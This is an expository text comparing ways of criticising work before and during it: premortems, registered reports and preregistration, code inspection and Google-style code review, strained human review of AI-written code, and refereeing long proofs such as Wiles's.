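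Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident already. The leader of a premortem tells everyone that the plan has failed, whether the plan is good or bad, so participants will list reasons either way. A long list is therefore weak evidence that the plan is bad. An experimenter who tests only one plan can't tell whether the method makes people doubt bad plans more than good ones. If it makes them doubt both equally, it could lead teams to abandon good plans.

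People may also blame their imagined failures on things they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a pilot and three preregistered studies in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining a good result, but they also led people to blame more of their failures on causes such as luck or the weather. When participants were then given a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction, those who had done a premortem were no more likely to take it. These participants were working on personal goals, and a project team that has to respond together to the problems it lists might behave differently.

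A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, as Collins describes it, comes closer to testing whether a premortem finds real problems. In it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

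The torpedo scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious risks its planners had missed. Premortem teams were better at finding those risks. But the teams worked only on paper, so the experiment can't show whether their revised plans would have worked.

In one of the few experiments in which people carried out their plans, 52 Army cadets worked in teams to complete six timed field exercises. They evaluated their plans with a premortem in half of the exercises and a standard military procedure in the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or finish. The result is encouraging, but it covers one small group and tasks much shorter than an engineering project.

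The research on appointed critics has similar limits. Many of the participants were students, and they usually worked briefly on a case they would never see again. Some researchers did recruit working managers. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied middle managers involved in strategic planning, but this was still a laboratory study. Researchers have seldom waited to see whether the better-rated decision led to a better result. The experiments support spending an hour on a premortem more strongly than they support any particular estimate of the benefit.

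### Whether the plan changes

Teams may list many risks in a plan and still change it little. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, each early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to reduce the risk. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but surprisingly few teams simplified their designs.

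On paper, a team can usually add a remedy without giving anything up. It might respond to the danger of too many levels by promising more frequent meetings. Cutting the levels would mean abandoning work that someone cares about. In Klein's software example, by contrast, the developers replaced the slow algorithm, a change anyone could have seen by comparing the plan before and after.

Counting the risks found will not reveal this problem. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) examined 39 premortems conducted over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, and reported that the technique greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. This evidence is more realistic than a classroom exercise, but it comes from the method's own users, and finding risks is only the first step. A project leader can also keep the plan from before the session and compare it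 with the revised version.

If the two versions are identical, the exercise may still have been worthwhile, because the plan may have been sound. The record should then give a reason for rejecting each serious objection. For the comet probe, a manager might name the test in which the team had already tried the parachute at the expected speed. If the manager writes only that the team "will monitor the risk", the session has probably made the plan look more careful without improving it.

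The leader should also decide in advance what the participants may change. If the launch date, the budget and the design are all fixed, the critics can change little except the wording. The leader may have good reasons to fix some of these, but should tell the participants which ones are fixed before asking them to attack the plan.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that when officials hold a premortem on US government strategy, the results, or the mere fact that the session took place, may leak to the press or Congress and reduce support for the strategy. Participants may also use the exercise to weaken a plan, or prolong the process in a futile effort to remove all risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their own sessions quietly, with a trusted group and no written record.

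Their caution probably helped people speak freely, but it also makes it hard to check later whether the planners answered a serious objection. A leader in the same position could keep the discussion private and record only the resulting changes to the plan and who is responsible for each.

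## Reviewing a study before its results exist

A premortem takes place before a team commits to a plan, but scientists usually get outside criticism only after a study is over, when they send the finished paper to a journal. By then, a reviewer who finds a fault in the design can do little except point it out. Reviewers also know the results, so they may excuse a weak design if the result is exciting or reject a sound study if it is dull. Because reviewers and editors tend to prefer positive results (those that support the hypothesis), authors have a reason to leave negative results unpublished or to adjust the analysis until they get a positive one.

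A registered report is a study whose question and methods other researchers review before the results exist. If the plan passes, the journal gives it in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. Journals have offered the format since 2013, and more than 300 were offering it by 2022 (Henderson and Chambers, *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*).

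### What reviewers can demand at the first stage

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a premortem helps teams find real faults in a plan. The psychologist first writes the stage 1 manuscript of a registered report, which contains the introduction, hypotheses, methods, planned analysis and any pilot data, but no main results. The psychologist then sends it to Peer Community In (PCI), a non-profit organization in which researchers review each other's work for free. Some journals have agreed to accept PCI's decisions on registered reports without further review.

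Under PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers*, an editor checks that the manuscript meets the criteria or comes close, then sends it to specialists. They judge whether the question is scientifically valid, the hypotheses are plausible, and the methods are sound and feasible. The plan must also be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the study, and it should include checks on whether the data can answer the question.

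If the psychologist intends to give every team a faulty plan, a reviewer at stage 1 can ask that some teams get a sound one for comparison. Nobody has recruited participants yet, so the psychologist can still change the design. The reviewer can also ask for a larger sample. Published effects tend to be too large, because studies that found small ones often stay unpublished, so the platform advises authors to base the sample size on the lowest available or meaningful estimate.

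Authors who test hypotheses must also fill in a table that links each question to a prediction, a sample size and a statistical test. In the same row they state how they will interpret each possible result and which theory it could prove wrong. The psychologist might write that if premortem teams doubt the sound plan as much as the faulty one, the method only makes people gloomier. That conclusion requires a test that can show the two levels of doubt are about equal, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists. Rival camps sometimes agree on such a table, which a later section covers.

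Publishers disagree about whether reviewers may object that a question is unimportant. PCI Registered Reports tells reviewers to ignore importance, novelty and timeliness, but Cambridge University Press' *How to peer review Registered Reports* lists the importance of the question first among the factors to consider. An author can answer an objection about sample size by recruiting more people, but has no comparable answer to a reviewer who thinks the question is unimportant.

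### What the journal can still reject

Once the plan has in-principle acceptance, the platform deposits it in a public repository, where authors can keep it private for up to four years. The psychologist runs the study, adds the results and discussion, and submits the stage 2 manuscript. The stage 1 reviewers then review it with much less power than before, as the table shows.

| What a reviewer notices | At stage 1 | At stage 2 |
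|---|---|---|
| The sample is too small | The editor can require a larger one | The authors may have to discuss the limitation |
| A hypothesis is vague | The authors can rewrite it | The approved wording stays |
| A useful analysis is missing | The authors can add it to the plan | The reviewer can suggest it, but the authors can usually decline |
| The authors departed from the procedure | Does not arise | The editor can reject the paper |
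| A crucial check on data quality failed | Does not arise | The editor can reject the paper in severe cases |
| The conclusions go beyond the evidence | Reviewers check the planned interpretations | The authors must correct them to pass |
| The result is negative or inconclusive | Nobody knows yet | Not a ground for rejection |

The ban on new objections to the design protects authors from reviewers who dislike the results. Reviewers who expected premortems to work would probably look harder for faults if the study found that they didn't. Each objection could be reasonable, but if they would have let the same faults pass after a welcome result, the journal would still favour one answer.

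The rule's drawback is that a serious flaw everyone missed at stage 1 will usually get into print. If the authors, the reviewers and the editor all agree that a planned analysis was badly flawed, the authors can leave its outcome out of the results and explain why. Otherwise they normally have to do no more than discuss the flaw in the paper. Engineers could not accept such a rule for bridges, because wrongly passing one can kill people, but a journal can accept it more easily because readers learn about the flaw along with the result.

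Reviewers do not always keep to the rule. By May 2026, 13 authors had described stage 2 at PCI on Cardiff University's *Registered Reports* feedback site, where authors and reviewers can rate journals. Five said reviewers or editors had reassessed approved parts of the manuscript to a minor extent, one said to a major extent, and four said not at all. None of the 13 felt pressed to run analyses they thought invalid or unnecessary, and none of the 12 authors who rated Royal Society Open Science there felt coerced into needless changes at stage 2. These authors chose to respond, and all 13 at PCI had had their papers accepted, so we can't tell from their ratings how often reviewers break the rule.

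### Checks that do not depend on the answer

If the psychologist finds no benefit from premortems, a reviewer may reasonably ask whether the experiment could have detected one. Registered reports address this with outcome-neutral checks. These are tests of data quality that the authors specify before seeing the results, and they do not depend on whether the main hypothesis is true.

One kind is the positive control, in which researchers look for something they already know is there. PCI Registered Reports gives the example of a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to search for signs of life on Earth. If its instruments had found none here, their failure to find life on another planet would have meant little. The psychologist could plant an obvious fault in the plan, such as a launch date that falls before the engine arrives. If most teams miss it, they were probably not reading carefully,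 and the experiment provides little evidence about premortems.

Other checks look for ceiling and floor effects. If teams find every planted fault without a premortem, a premortem can't improve their score, and if no team finds any, the task may be too hard to show a difference. A pilot study can reveal such problems before stage 1. Because everyone agrees on these checks before the results are known, reviewers can legitimately reject uninformative data at stage 2.

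### Whether the format changes what journals publish

Registered reports find support for their hypotheses much less often than ordinary papers do. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested had a positive result in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, according to Pick, Takola and colleagues in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. They also cite a 2019 comparison by Allen and Mehler, which put the shares at 49.5% for registered reports and 80 to 95% for ordinary papers.

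A 96% share of positive results is suspicious because it is higher than we would expect even if every hypothesis were true. Researchers conventionally aim for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. At those rates, if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of studies would have a positive result. We would expect a 44% share if about 52% of the hypotheses were true (0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 5% ≈ 44%).

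Selective publication and flexible analysis would both explain the excess of positive results in ordinary papers, and registered reports are designed to prevent them. But part of the gap may have other causes. The researchers counted partial support for a hypothesis as positive, which raises the figure for ordinary papers. Authors may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses, or for repeating a finding they doubt, because in-principle acceptance protects them if the result is negative. A gap of 52 percentage points is hard to explain by these choices alone, but the comparison can't show how much of it the format caused.

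Bad experiments also produce negative results, so a lower share of positive results does not by itself mean better research. Soderberg and colleagues therefore asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers (*Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, Center for Open Science, 2021). Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind in random order and rated the question and methods before reading the results.

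Registered reports had better average ratings than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. They did substantially better on the rigour of the methods and analysis and on overall quality. They did only slightly better on the novelty of the question and on whether the findings would inspire new research, and the data for these two criteria were also compatible with ordinary papers being slightly better.

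Choosing comparison papers by the same authors removes some differences between researchers, but a careful researcher may still save the best-prepared study for the more demanding format. The registered reports had also survived stage 1, so they could be better either because reviewers improved the plans or because they rejected weak ones. Readers benefit in both cases, but an author who wants to know whether review will improve a particular plan needs to know which explanation is right. The researchers called their evidence preliminary and wanted a randomized trial.

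### Preregistration without a reviewer

Researchers can also preregister a study. Before they collect or analyse the data, they deposit a time-stamped plan that they can't later alter. Anyone can then compare the plan with the paper. But usually nobody reviews the plan, and no journal promises to publish the result.

Preregistration appears to do less than a registered report. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, excluding registered reports from both groups. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effect sizes were smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36 on a correlation scale), but the difference was not statistically significant.

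The preregistered studies were better planned in at least one respect. Researchers had calculated the sample size they needed in 55% of them, compared with 23% of the other studies, and the median sample was 216 rather than 116. Writing a plan down may make people think about it even if nobody reads it. Larger samples also detect more true effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not reveal one.

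One reason for the weaker effect is that many preregistered plans are too vague to constrain the analysis. Pick and colleagues also report that authors often depart from their plans without disclosing it. They cite a 2024 study by Brodeur and colleagues in which preregistration prevented researchers from fishing for a significant result only when it included a specific analysis plan. A stage 1 reviewer can demand that detail, and a stage 2 reviewer compares the plan with what the authors did. Preregistration also doesn't prevent selective publication, because a journal can still reject a preregistered study with a dull result.

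The 44% for registered reports and the 69% for preregistered studies are not directly comparable. Scheel and colleagues took the first hypothesis in each paper, which is often the main one, while van den Akker and colleagues counted results throughout each paper. The method makes a large difference, since ordinary papers had 96% positive results by the first and 68% by the second.

Researchers who preregister may also be more conscientious or more junior than those who don't. If so, their studies might have looked better even without the plan, which makes the lack of a difference in positive results more disappointing. Pick and colleagues consider the evidence for registered reports much clearer than that for preregistration. They write for an open-science society sponsored by both PCI and the Center for Open Science, though they state that neither had a role in the appraisal. Without a randomized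 trial, the case for prior review rests partly on a plausible mechanism and partly on these imperfect comparisons.

### How long authors wait

Authors start their studies later when the plan must be reviewed first. Four plans that PCI Registered Reports accepted in July 2024 had taken 119, 142, 172 and 236 days from submission, including the time authors spent on revisions. The 142-day plan went through three rounds of review and the 236-day plan only two, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to the delay.

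By May 2026, 36 authors had answered Cardiff University's question about stage 1 at PCI. Five reported one round of review, 16 reported two, seven reported three and five reported four. One author reported seven rounds and another reported eight.

Researchers who submit ordinary papers also wait for a decision. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* covers 99 manuscripts that the journal sent to reviewers and decided on. The first decision took 139 days on average, down from 175 in 2024, with a median of 117. Researchers who have already finished a study can start another while they wait, but those submitting a registered report have to delay the study itself, possibly while paying staff. *Editorial Perspective*, an article on incentives in mental health research, points out that this delay is a particular barrier for people on short contracts or near the end of a doctorate.

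To shorten the wait for reviews, PCI offers scheduled review. The authors first submit a one-page summary of the study. If the editor thinks it suitable, reviewers agree to read the full manuscript during a particular week at least six weeks later, and the authors write it in the meantime. Reviewers can keep that week free. Chris Chambers, a psychologist who helped develop registered reports, wrote in a presentation that the wait after full submission then falls to "days rather than weeks" (Chambers (2021)).

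Scheduling speeds up only the first round. The platform estimates that this round normally takes four to eight weeks, so reducing it to one week saves three to seven weeks. The four plans from July 2024 each took 17 to 34 weeks in total. The saving is useful, but authors who need several revisions will still wait months.

A funder can save more time by reviewing the plan jointly with the platform. If both approve, the researchers receive their money and in-principle acceptance together, and don't have to defend the same design twice. Authors with a fixed start date can begin collecting data before the review ends, but the platform then requires stronger safeguards, such as stricter statistical thresholds or an analyst who doesn't know which group is which. Reviewers may also have to reject the study over a flaw that the authors could have fixed before data collection began.

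Of 20 people who described a stage 1 review for PCI on the Cardiff site, 18 had spent several hours on it and two had spent several days. Seventeen of the 20 were or had been PCI staff, so they may have been unusually willing to spend the time. PCI bans reviewers from using AI to generate reviews, but they may use it to translate or correct their own text.

Prior review does not seem to prevent people from finishing their studies. The Royal Society's *Registered reports* (2022) describes a scheme for rapid assessment of Covid-19 proposals. The scheme received 19 proposals in two and a half years and accepted 15 in principle, and two thirds of those 15 had already led to published papers. Publication can be slow to start at journals new to the format, though. Pariente (2022), in *Premiering pre-registration at PLOS Biology*, reports that the journal published its first registered report two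 years after it began offering them.

### Plans that do not fit the format

Another objection, besides delay, is that much research starts without a hypothesis. A biologist who has just found an unfamiliar organism, for example, needs to look at it before deciding what to test. Chambers and his colleagues designed registered reports mainly for studies that test a stated prediction.

The platform's rules leave some room for exploration. Authors can propose to measure something without predicting the answer, and at stage 2 they can report unplanned analyses under a separate heading. If an unexpected finding deserves a further experiment, they can submit that experiment for stage 1 review and add it to the same paper. A long project can produce several papers from one approved plan. These options don't help a researcher who doesn't yet know what to measure. That researcher should probably explore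 first, then use a registered report to test any findings.

An approved plan may also have to change, for example because a machine breaks or a supplier withdraws a product. The authors must then consult the editor before they finish collecting data. PCI Registered Reports expects to approve essential changes quickly if they don't add much risk of bias. A larger change sends the plan back to stage 1, and authors who withdraw must let the platform publish the reason. *Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution* notes that other journals handle deviations differently, so authors should read the rules before submitting. Of the 13 authors who had reached stage 2 at PCI, 12 said the reviewers and editor had not been too inflexible about necessary changes, and the other didn't know.

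Early review may also give reviewers too much control over someone else's study. Among 34 authors whose plans PCI had accepted, 29 did not feel coerced into making invalid or unnecessary changes, three felt somewhat coerced and one felt heavily coerced. These answers are encouraging, but they leave out authors whose plans were rejected, who would be the most likely to complain.

### Attempts in machine learning

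NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted a hypothesis and an experimental protocol, which reviewers judged before the authors ran the main experiments. If a proposal was accepted, its authors could then run the experiments and publish the results, including negative ones. A workshop has a fixed deadline, so reviewers know in advance when proposals will arrive, as they do in scheduled review.

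Some parts of the format are harder to use in machine learning. Someone comparing two ways of training a small model might get the answer overnight, while a psychologist can't recruit 200 people unnoticed over a weekend. The machine learning author could run the experiment first and submit the plan only if the result looked good. PCI refuses studies whose authors already know the outcome, but for existing data it sometimes has to rely on their word. Where experiments are this quick, waiting months for permission to run one also makes little sense, and a reviewer could ask for another run.

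The format suits expensive experiments better, such as a training run that a laboratory can afford only once. Finding a design fault before such a run could save far more than the review costs. The authors would still have to plan for new models appearing while they wait. The protocol could give a rule for choosing a model on the day the experiment starts, instead of naming one in advance, and reviewers could approve the rule.

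## Reviewing work in small pieces while it is built

A registered report receives its hardest criticism before the work begins, which suits authors who can write down the whole plan. Programmers seldom can, because they learn what a program needs while they write it and often keep changing it for years after release. Software teams therefore review their work in pieces as they build it. Since the 1970s the pieces have become much smaller, and most teams have stopped holding meetings to review them.

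### Formal inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that programmers at IBM had used for about three years. The designer, the coder, a tester and a trained moderator inspect a finished design or piece of code. The moderator preferably comes from an unrelated project. Each member first studies the material alone. The team then meets for at most two hours while one member, usually the coder, explains every piece of logic in their own words and the others look for errors.

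The moderator records each error and its severity but doesn't let the team search for solutions, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. After the meeting, the author fixes the errors and the moderator confirms that all of them are resolved, a check the Genesis Red Team's procedure lacked. If the author has reworked more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

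This thoroughness takes a lot of time. At Fagan's planning rates for operating systems and similar software, each member prepares 125 lines of code an hour and the meeting covers 150 lines an hour. Inspecting a thousand lines therefore takes four people a combined 59 hours or so, not counting the time to fix errors.

Fagan reported that inspections saved more time than they took. In one study at IBM, they raised coding productivity by 23%, counting the hours spent on inspections. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements in 46.5 working days, when the company's estimating software had predicted 62. Inspections found 82% of the known errors, and the programmers' own tests found the rest. No more turned up in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. But this was a single program, and the saving depends on how accurate the estimate was. Fagan warned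 that his results would not represent every situation.

### From submitted change to approval

Most organizations now use a lighter procedure called code review, in which one or two colleagues read a small change in a shared online tool. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied code review at Google in *Modern Code Review* (2018). They analysed logs of about 9 million changes from January 2014 to July 2016, interviewed 12 employees, and received 44 responses to a survey asking engineers about a change they had just made.

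Google's main review tool is called Critique, and Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, in *Critique*, explain how it works. If the comet probe's programmers used it to change how their software reads the deceleration sensor, the review would go as follows:

1. The author uploads the change, and automatic checks look for common mistakes.
2. The author looks at the change as a reviewer will see it, then sends it to one or more colleagues.
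3. A reviewer compares the new lines with the old ones and writes comments. The author must deal with each comment unless the reviewer has marked it as optional or informational.
4. The author edits the code or replies to the comments, and uploads a new version. The reviewer may then comment again.
5. The reviewer approves the change by marking it "LGTM", short for "looks good to me".
6. The author commits the change, which means adding it to the shared code, provided the final automatic tests find no problem.

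A comment the author must address is a blocking objection, and the author's edit or reply is its disposition. The author can reject a comment by explaining why the code should stay as it is, but still needs the reviewer's approval. In an emergency, the author can commit the change and have it reviewed afterwards.

| | Formal inspection | Code review at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A finished design or piece of code | A change, with a median size of 24 lines |
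| People | About four, including the author and a trained moderator | The author and usually one reviewer |
| Setting | Meetings of up to two hours | An online tool that each person uses when convenient |
| Comments | Errors only, with solutions left for later | Anything about the change, including suggested edits |
| Closing | The moderator checks every correction | The reviewer approves, and may trust the author with minor corrections |

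### Rules that keep reviews moving

Google strongly encourages developers to keep code changes small. In the study by Sadowski and colleagues, about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files, and over 10% altered a single line. Earlier research cited in the study had found that larger changes wait longer and receive fewer useful comments.

Google also uses few reviewers. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one. In 2013, Rigby and Bird compared projects at AMD, Microsoft and elsewhere and found that two reviewers were typical. They concluded that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects, because additional reviewers added few comments. But at Google, additional reviewers did add comments. Neither finding shows how many reviewers a change needs, because both count comments, and a comment may point out a serious fault or a spelling mistake.

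Reviewers also need to know when someone is waiting for them. Critique, Google's code review tool, shows the names of the people who need to act next in bold, and they are expected to respond promptly. Many teams rotate incoming changes among reviewers, taking account of workload and holidays. At Google the median wait for a first response was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. The median time for the whole review was under four hours, compared with 15 to 20 hours in the projects at AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS that Rigby and Bird studied.

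These medians give little information about reviews that stall. The Google study left out changes not yet committed when it was done, so it doesn't count a change that its author abandoned after three weeks of argument. Some interviewees described colleagues who dragged out a review or withheld approval to make someone change their behaviour. A team can limit this by setting a deadline for the first response and letting the author go to another reviewer once it passes. One working day would be a reasonable starting point. Meta (2022) requires a review of every change, and its developers said in a survey that a review starts to feel slow after about 24 hours.

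Marking comments as optional saves further rounds, because a reviewer who would have named a variable differently can say so without holding up the change. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, by contrast, authors could not always tell why a draft was blocked. Over 80% of changes at Google needed at most one round of corrections. The study can't show which rule kept the number of rounds low, because Google applied them all together and had reviewed code since its early years.

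### What reviewers find and what they miss

Fagan's inspectors met only to find errors, but code reviewers seem to find fewer than people expect. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than expected. The reviews also spread knowledge and kept teams aware of each other's work.

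Similarly, all 44 respondents in the survey at Google considered code review valuable, but only two said that comments on their recent change had found a bug. That may still justify the time spent reviewing, which was a median of only 2.6 hours a week per developer. At that rate, reviewers would find about 900 bugs a day in Google's 20,000 daily changes. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows how a low rate per change can add up.

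Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to find bugs, according to an early employee who helped start the practice. Review also meant that at least two people knew each piece of code.

Someone who reads 24 lines at a time can easily miss a fault in the overall design. One programmer on the comet probe might run the parachute timer on the radio's clock. A month later, another might let the radio reset that clock after losing its signal. Each change works as its author intended, and someone reviewing one has little reason to look up the other. But with both in place, a lost signal could reset the timer's clock and stop the parachute from opening.

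Google's developers disagreed about whether code review was the right place to discuss design. Some teams wanted most of the design complete before the first review, while others wanted to work it out during the review. Fagan's teams inspected the design before anyone wrote the code. A team that uses only small reviews needs a similar check of the design, such as the reviews NASA holds before a project starts building.

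### Why reviews suddenly slow down

A team may review changes promptly for months and then fall days behind after a modest increase in work. In a simple model of a waiting line, if a reviewer can handle μ changes a day on average and λ arrive, the mean time from submission to the end of the review is 1/(μ − λ) days, which rises steeply as λ approaches μ.

If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, a review takes half a day on average. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days, so 19% more work makes authors wait four times as long. At 10 or more, the average wait keeps growing. At 10.5, the backlog grows by about one change every two days.

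The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that one reviewer takes them in order. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a change and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. On real teams, a rush of changes before a deadline makes the line longer than the formula predicts, but authors may shorten it by holding changes back when they see that the reviewer is busy.

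In the model, if every review took the same time, the mean at 9.5 arrivals would fall from two days to just over one, because no long review would hold up the short ones behind it. Small changes of similar size bring a team closer to this case, even if the total amount of reading stays the same.

A reviewer's free time keeps the line short, but a manager who sees an idle reviewer may be tempted to send more work. Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 cuts the reviewer's free time from 20% to 5%.

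### When AI writes the code

Programmers who use AI can produce changes much faster, but their colleagues don't read any faster as a result. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

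The 564 developers active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was that output after adoption was 1.46 times as high. The true effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

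Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first started using AI, and even that increase could strain a busy reviewer. In the waiting-line model, a 12% increase from 8 arrivals a day nearly doubles the mean review time, from 0.5 to 0.96 days.

By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It responded mainly by using automatic reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything.

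The model may explain why people also had to review faster. Suppose 8 changes a day had reached human reviewers who could handle 10. With the company's growth in pull requests and its lower rate of human review, about 19 a day would reach them (8 × 3.1 × 68/89). At the old pace, 1.5 times as many reviewers could handle only 15. The line would keep growing unless each review took less time, and approving a change without comment is an obvious way to save time.

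The company's overall delays don't show this strain. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure later fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company caught up by sending fewer changes through careful human review, which had not become faster.

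The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. The paper describes this as essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose by two thirds.

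This is weak evidence that the code was sound, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. The measures also miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues note. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it placed no limit on spending on AI tools.

### Who reviews AI-written code

Evidence from public software projects suggests that some AI-written code gets little human attention, though how much it gets depends heavily on who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories of AI research and development code from 224 organizations. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The review rate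 for those with traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

This suggests that a few contributors with many unreviewed changes account for much of the gap. The review rate fell below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who direct many AI agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so AI can't explain all of the difference. The study would also count AI-written code as human-written if developers left no trace of using AI.

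*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests that people wrote with AI without explicitly reviewing them. About two thirds of these pull requests came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Contributors with little ownership got their changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Google, by contrast, requires an owner's approval before someone who doesn't own a piece of code can change it.

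When people do review AI-written code, it may take more of their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds at their company, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

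AI reviewers can respond within seconds, which shortens the wait for review. It is much less clear how many faults they catch, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. If an AI writes a change, another AI reviews it and a person approves it without reading it, there may be no one who understands the code.

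A team can test its own AI reviewer by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many the reviewer reports, much like the positive control in a registered report. The sample should include faults that span several changes, like the shared clock on the comet probe, and the team should remove every planted fault before the code goes into use. He and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The test results can help the team do both.

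## Checking a long mathematical proof

For most of history, mathematicians could check a proof only by reading it. A journal editor usually sends a manuscript to one or two referees, who advise on whether the result is new, interesting and correct. Referees rarely verify every line. They try the main steps on simple cases, look most closely at the places where earlier attempts failed, and check whether the same argument would also prove something known to be false. For a proof of several hundred pages, the editor or the author can arrange a more thorough check.

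| Arrangement | How it works | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One referee | One specialist reads the whole proof and tests the main steps | The referee tires, or knows only some of the methods |
| Divided team | Each referee takes a chapter and sends the author questions | Nobody checks how the chapters fit together |
| Seminar | A group works through the proof in order and explains it aloud | It takes months, and the group can share a misunderstanding |
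| Formal proof | Someone rewrites the proof so that a computer program can check every step | The program may check the wrong statement |

### Why length matters

Suppose a proof has 300 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance that every step is right is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one error is about 26%. If checking removes nine errors in ten, the chance that an error remains falls to about 3%. But in a proof ten times as long, checked equally well, that chance is about 26% again.

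The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that a checker is equally likely to catch each one. In practice, an author who misunderstands a definition may misuse it in 20 places. For the same average number of errors, this clustering makes a proof more likely to have none, but a flawed proof then has many.

Referees' mistakes aren't independent of the author's either. A referee will probably notice a wrong sign, but may share a false belief common in the field. If half of all errors come from such beliefs and the referee catches only the other half, the chance that an error remains is about 14%, and a second referee with the same training won't reduce it. Many errors are easy to repair, though, so these figures overstate the chance that the theorem itself is false.

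### The gap in Wiles's proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, after working on it for seven years, mostly in secret. The journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided his manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees, who sent him questions as they read.

Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles at Princeton, worked line by line that summer through the chapter he was refereeing, with the French mathematician Luc Illusie. In August he asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. The step was supposed to limit the size of an algebraic object, but Wiles had not shown that the construction he used had all the properties it needed. Katz had missed the gap when he heard this material in a course Wiles gave at Princeton, partly as a check on the proof. A referee can stay on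 a step until it is justified, which is hard to do while keeping up with a lecture.

Wiles acknowledged the problem publicly in December. His former student Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994, and in September Wiles got around the gap by returning to an approach he had abandoned. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the repaired proof as two papers in 1995. The repair took about a year, but nobody had to argue over whether it was necessary, because Katz had asked about one step and Wiles could see for himself that he had no answer.

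### From 99% certain to a formal proof

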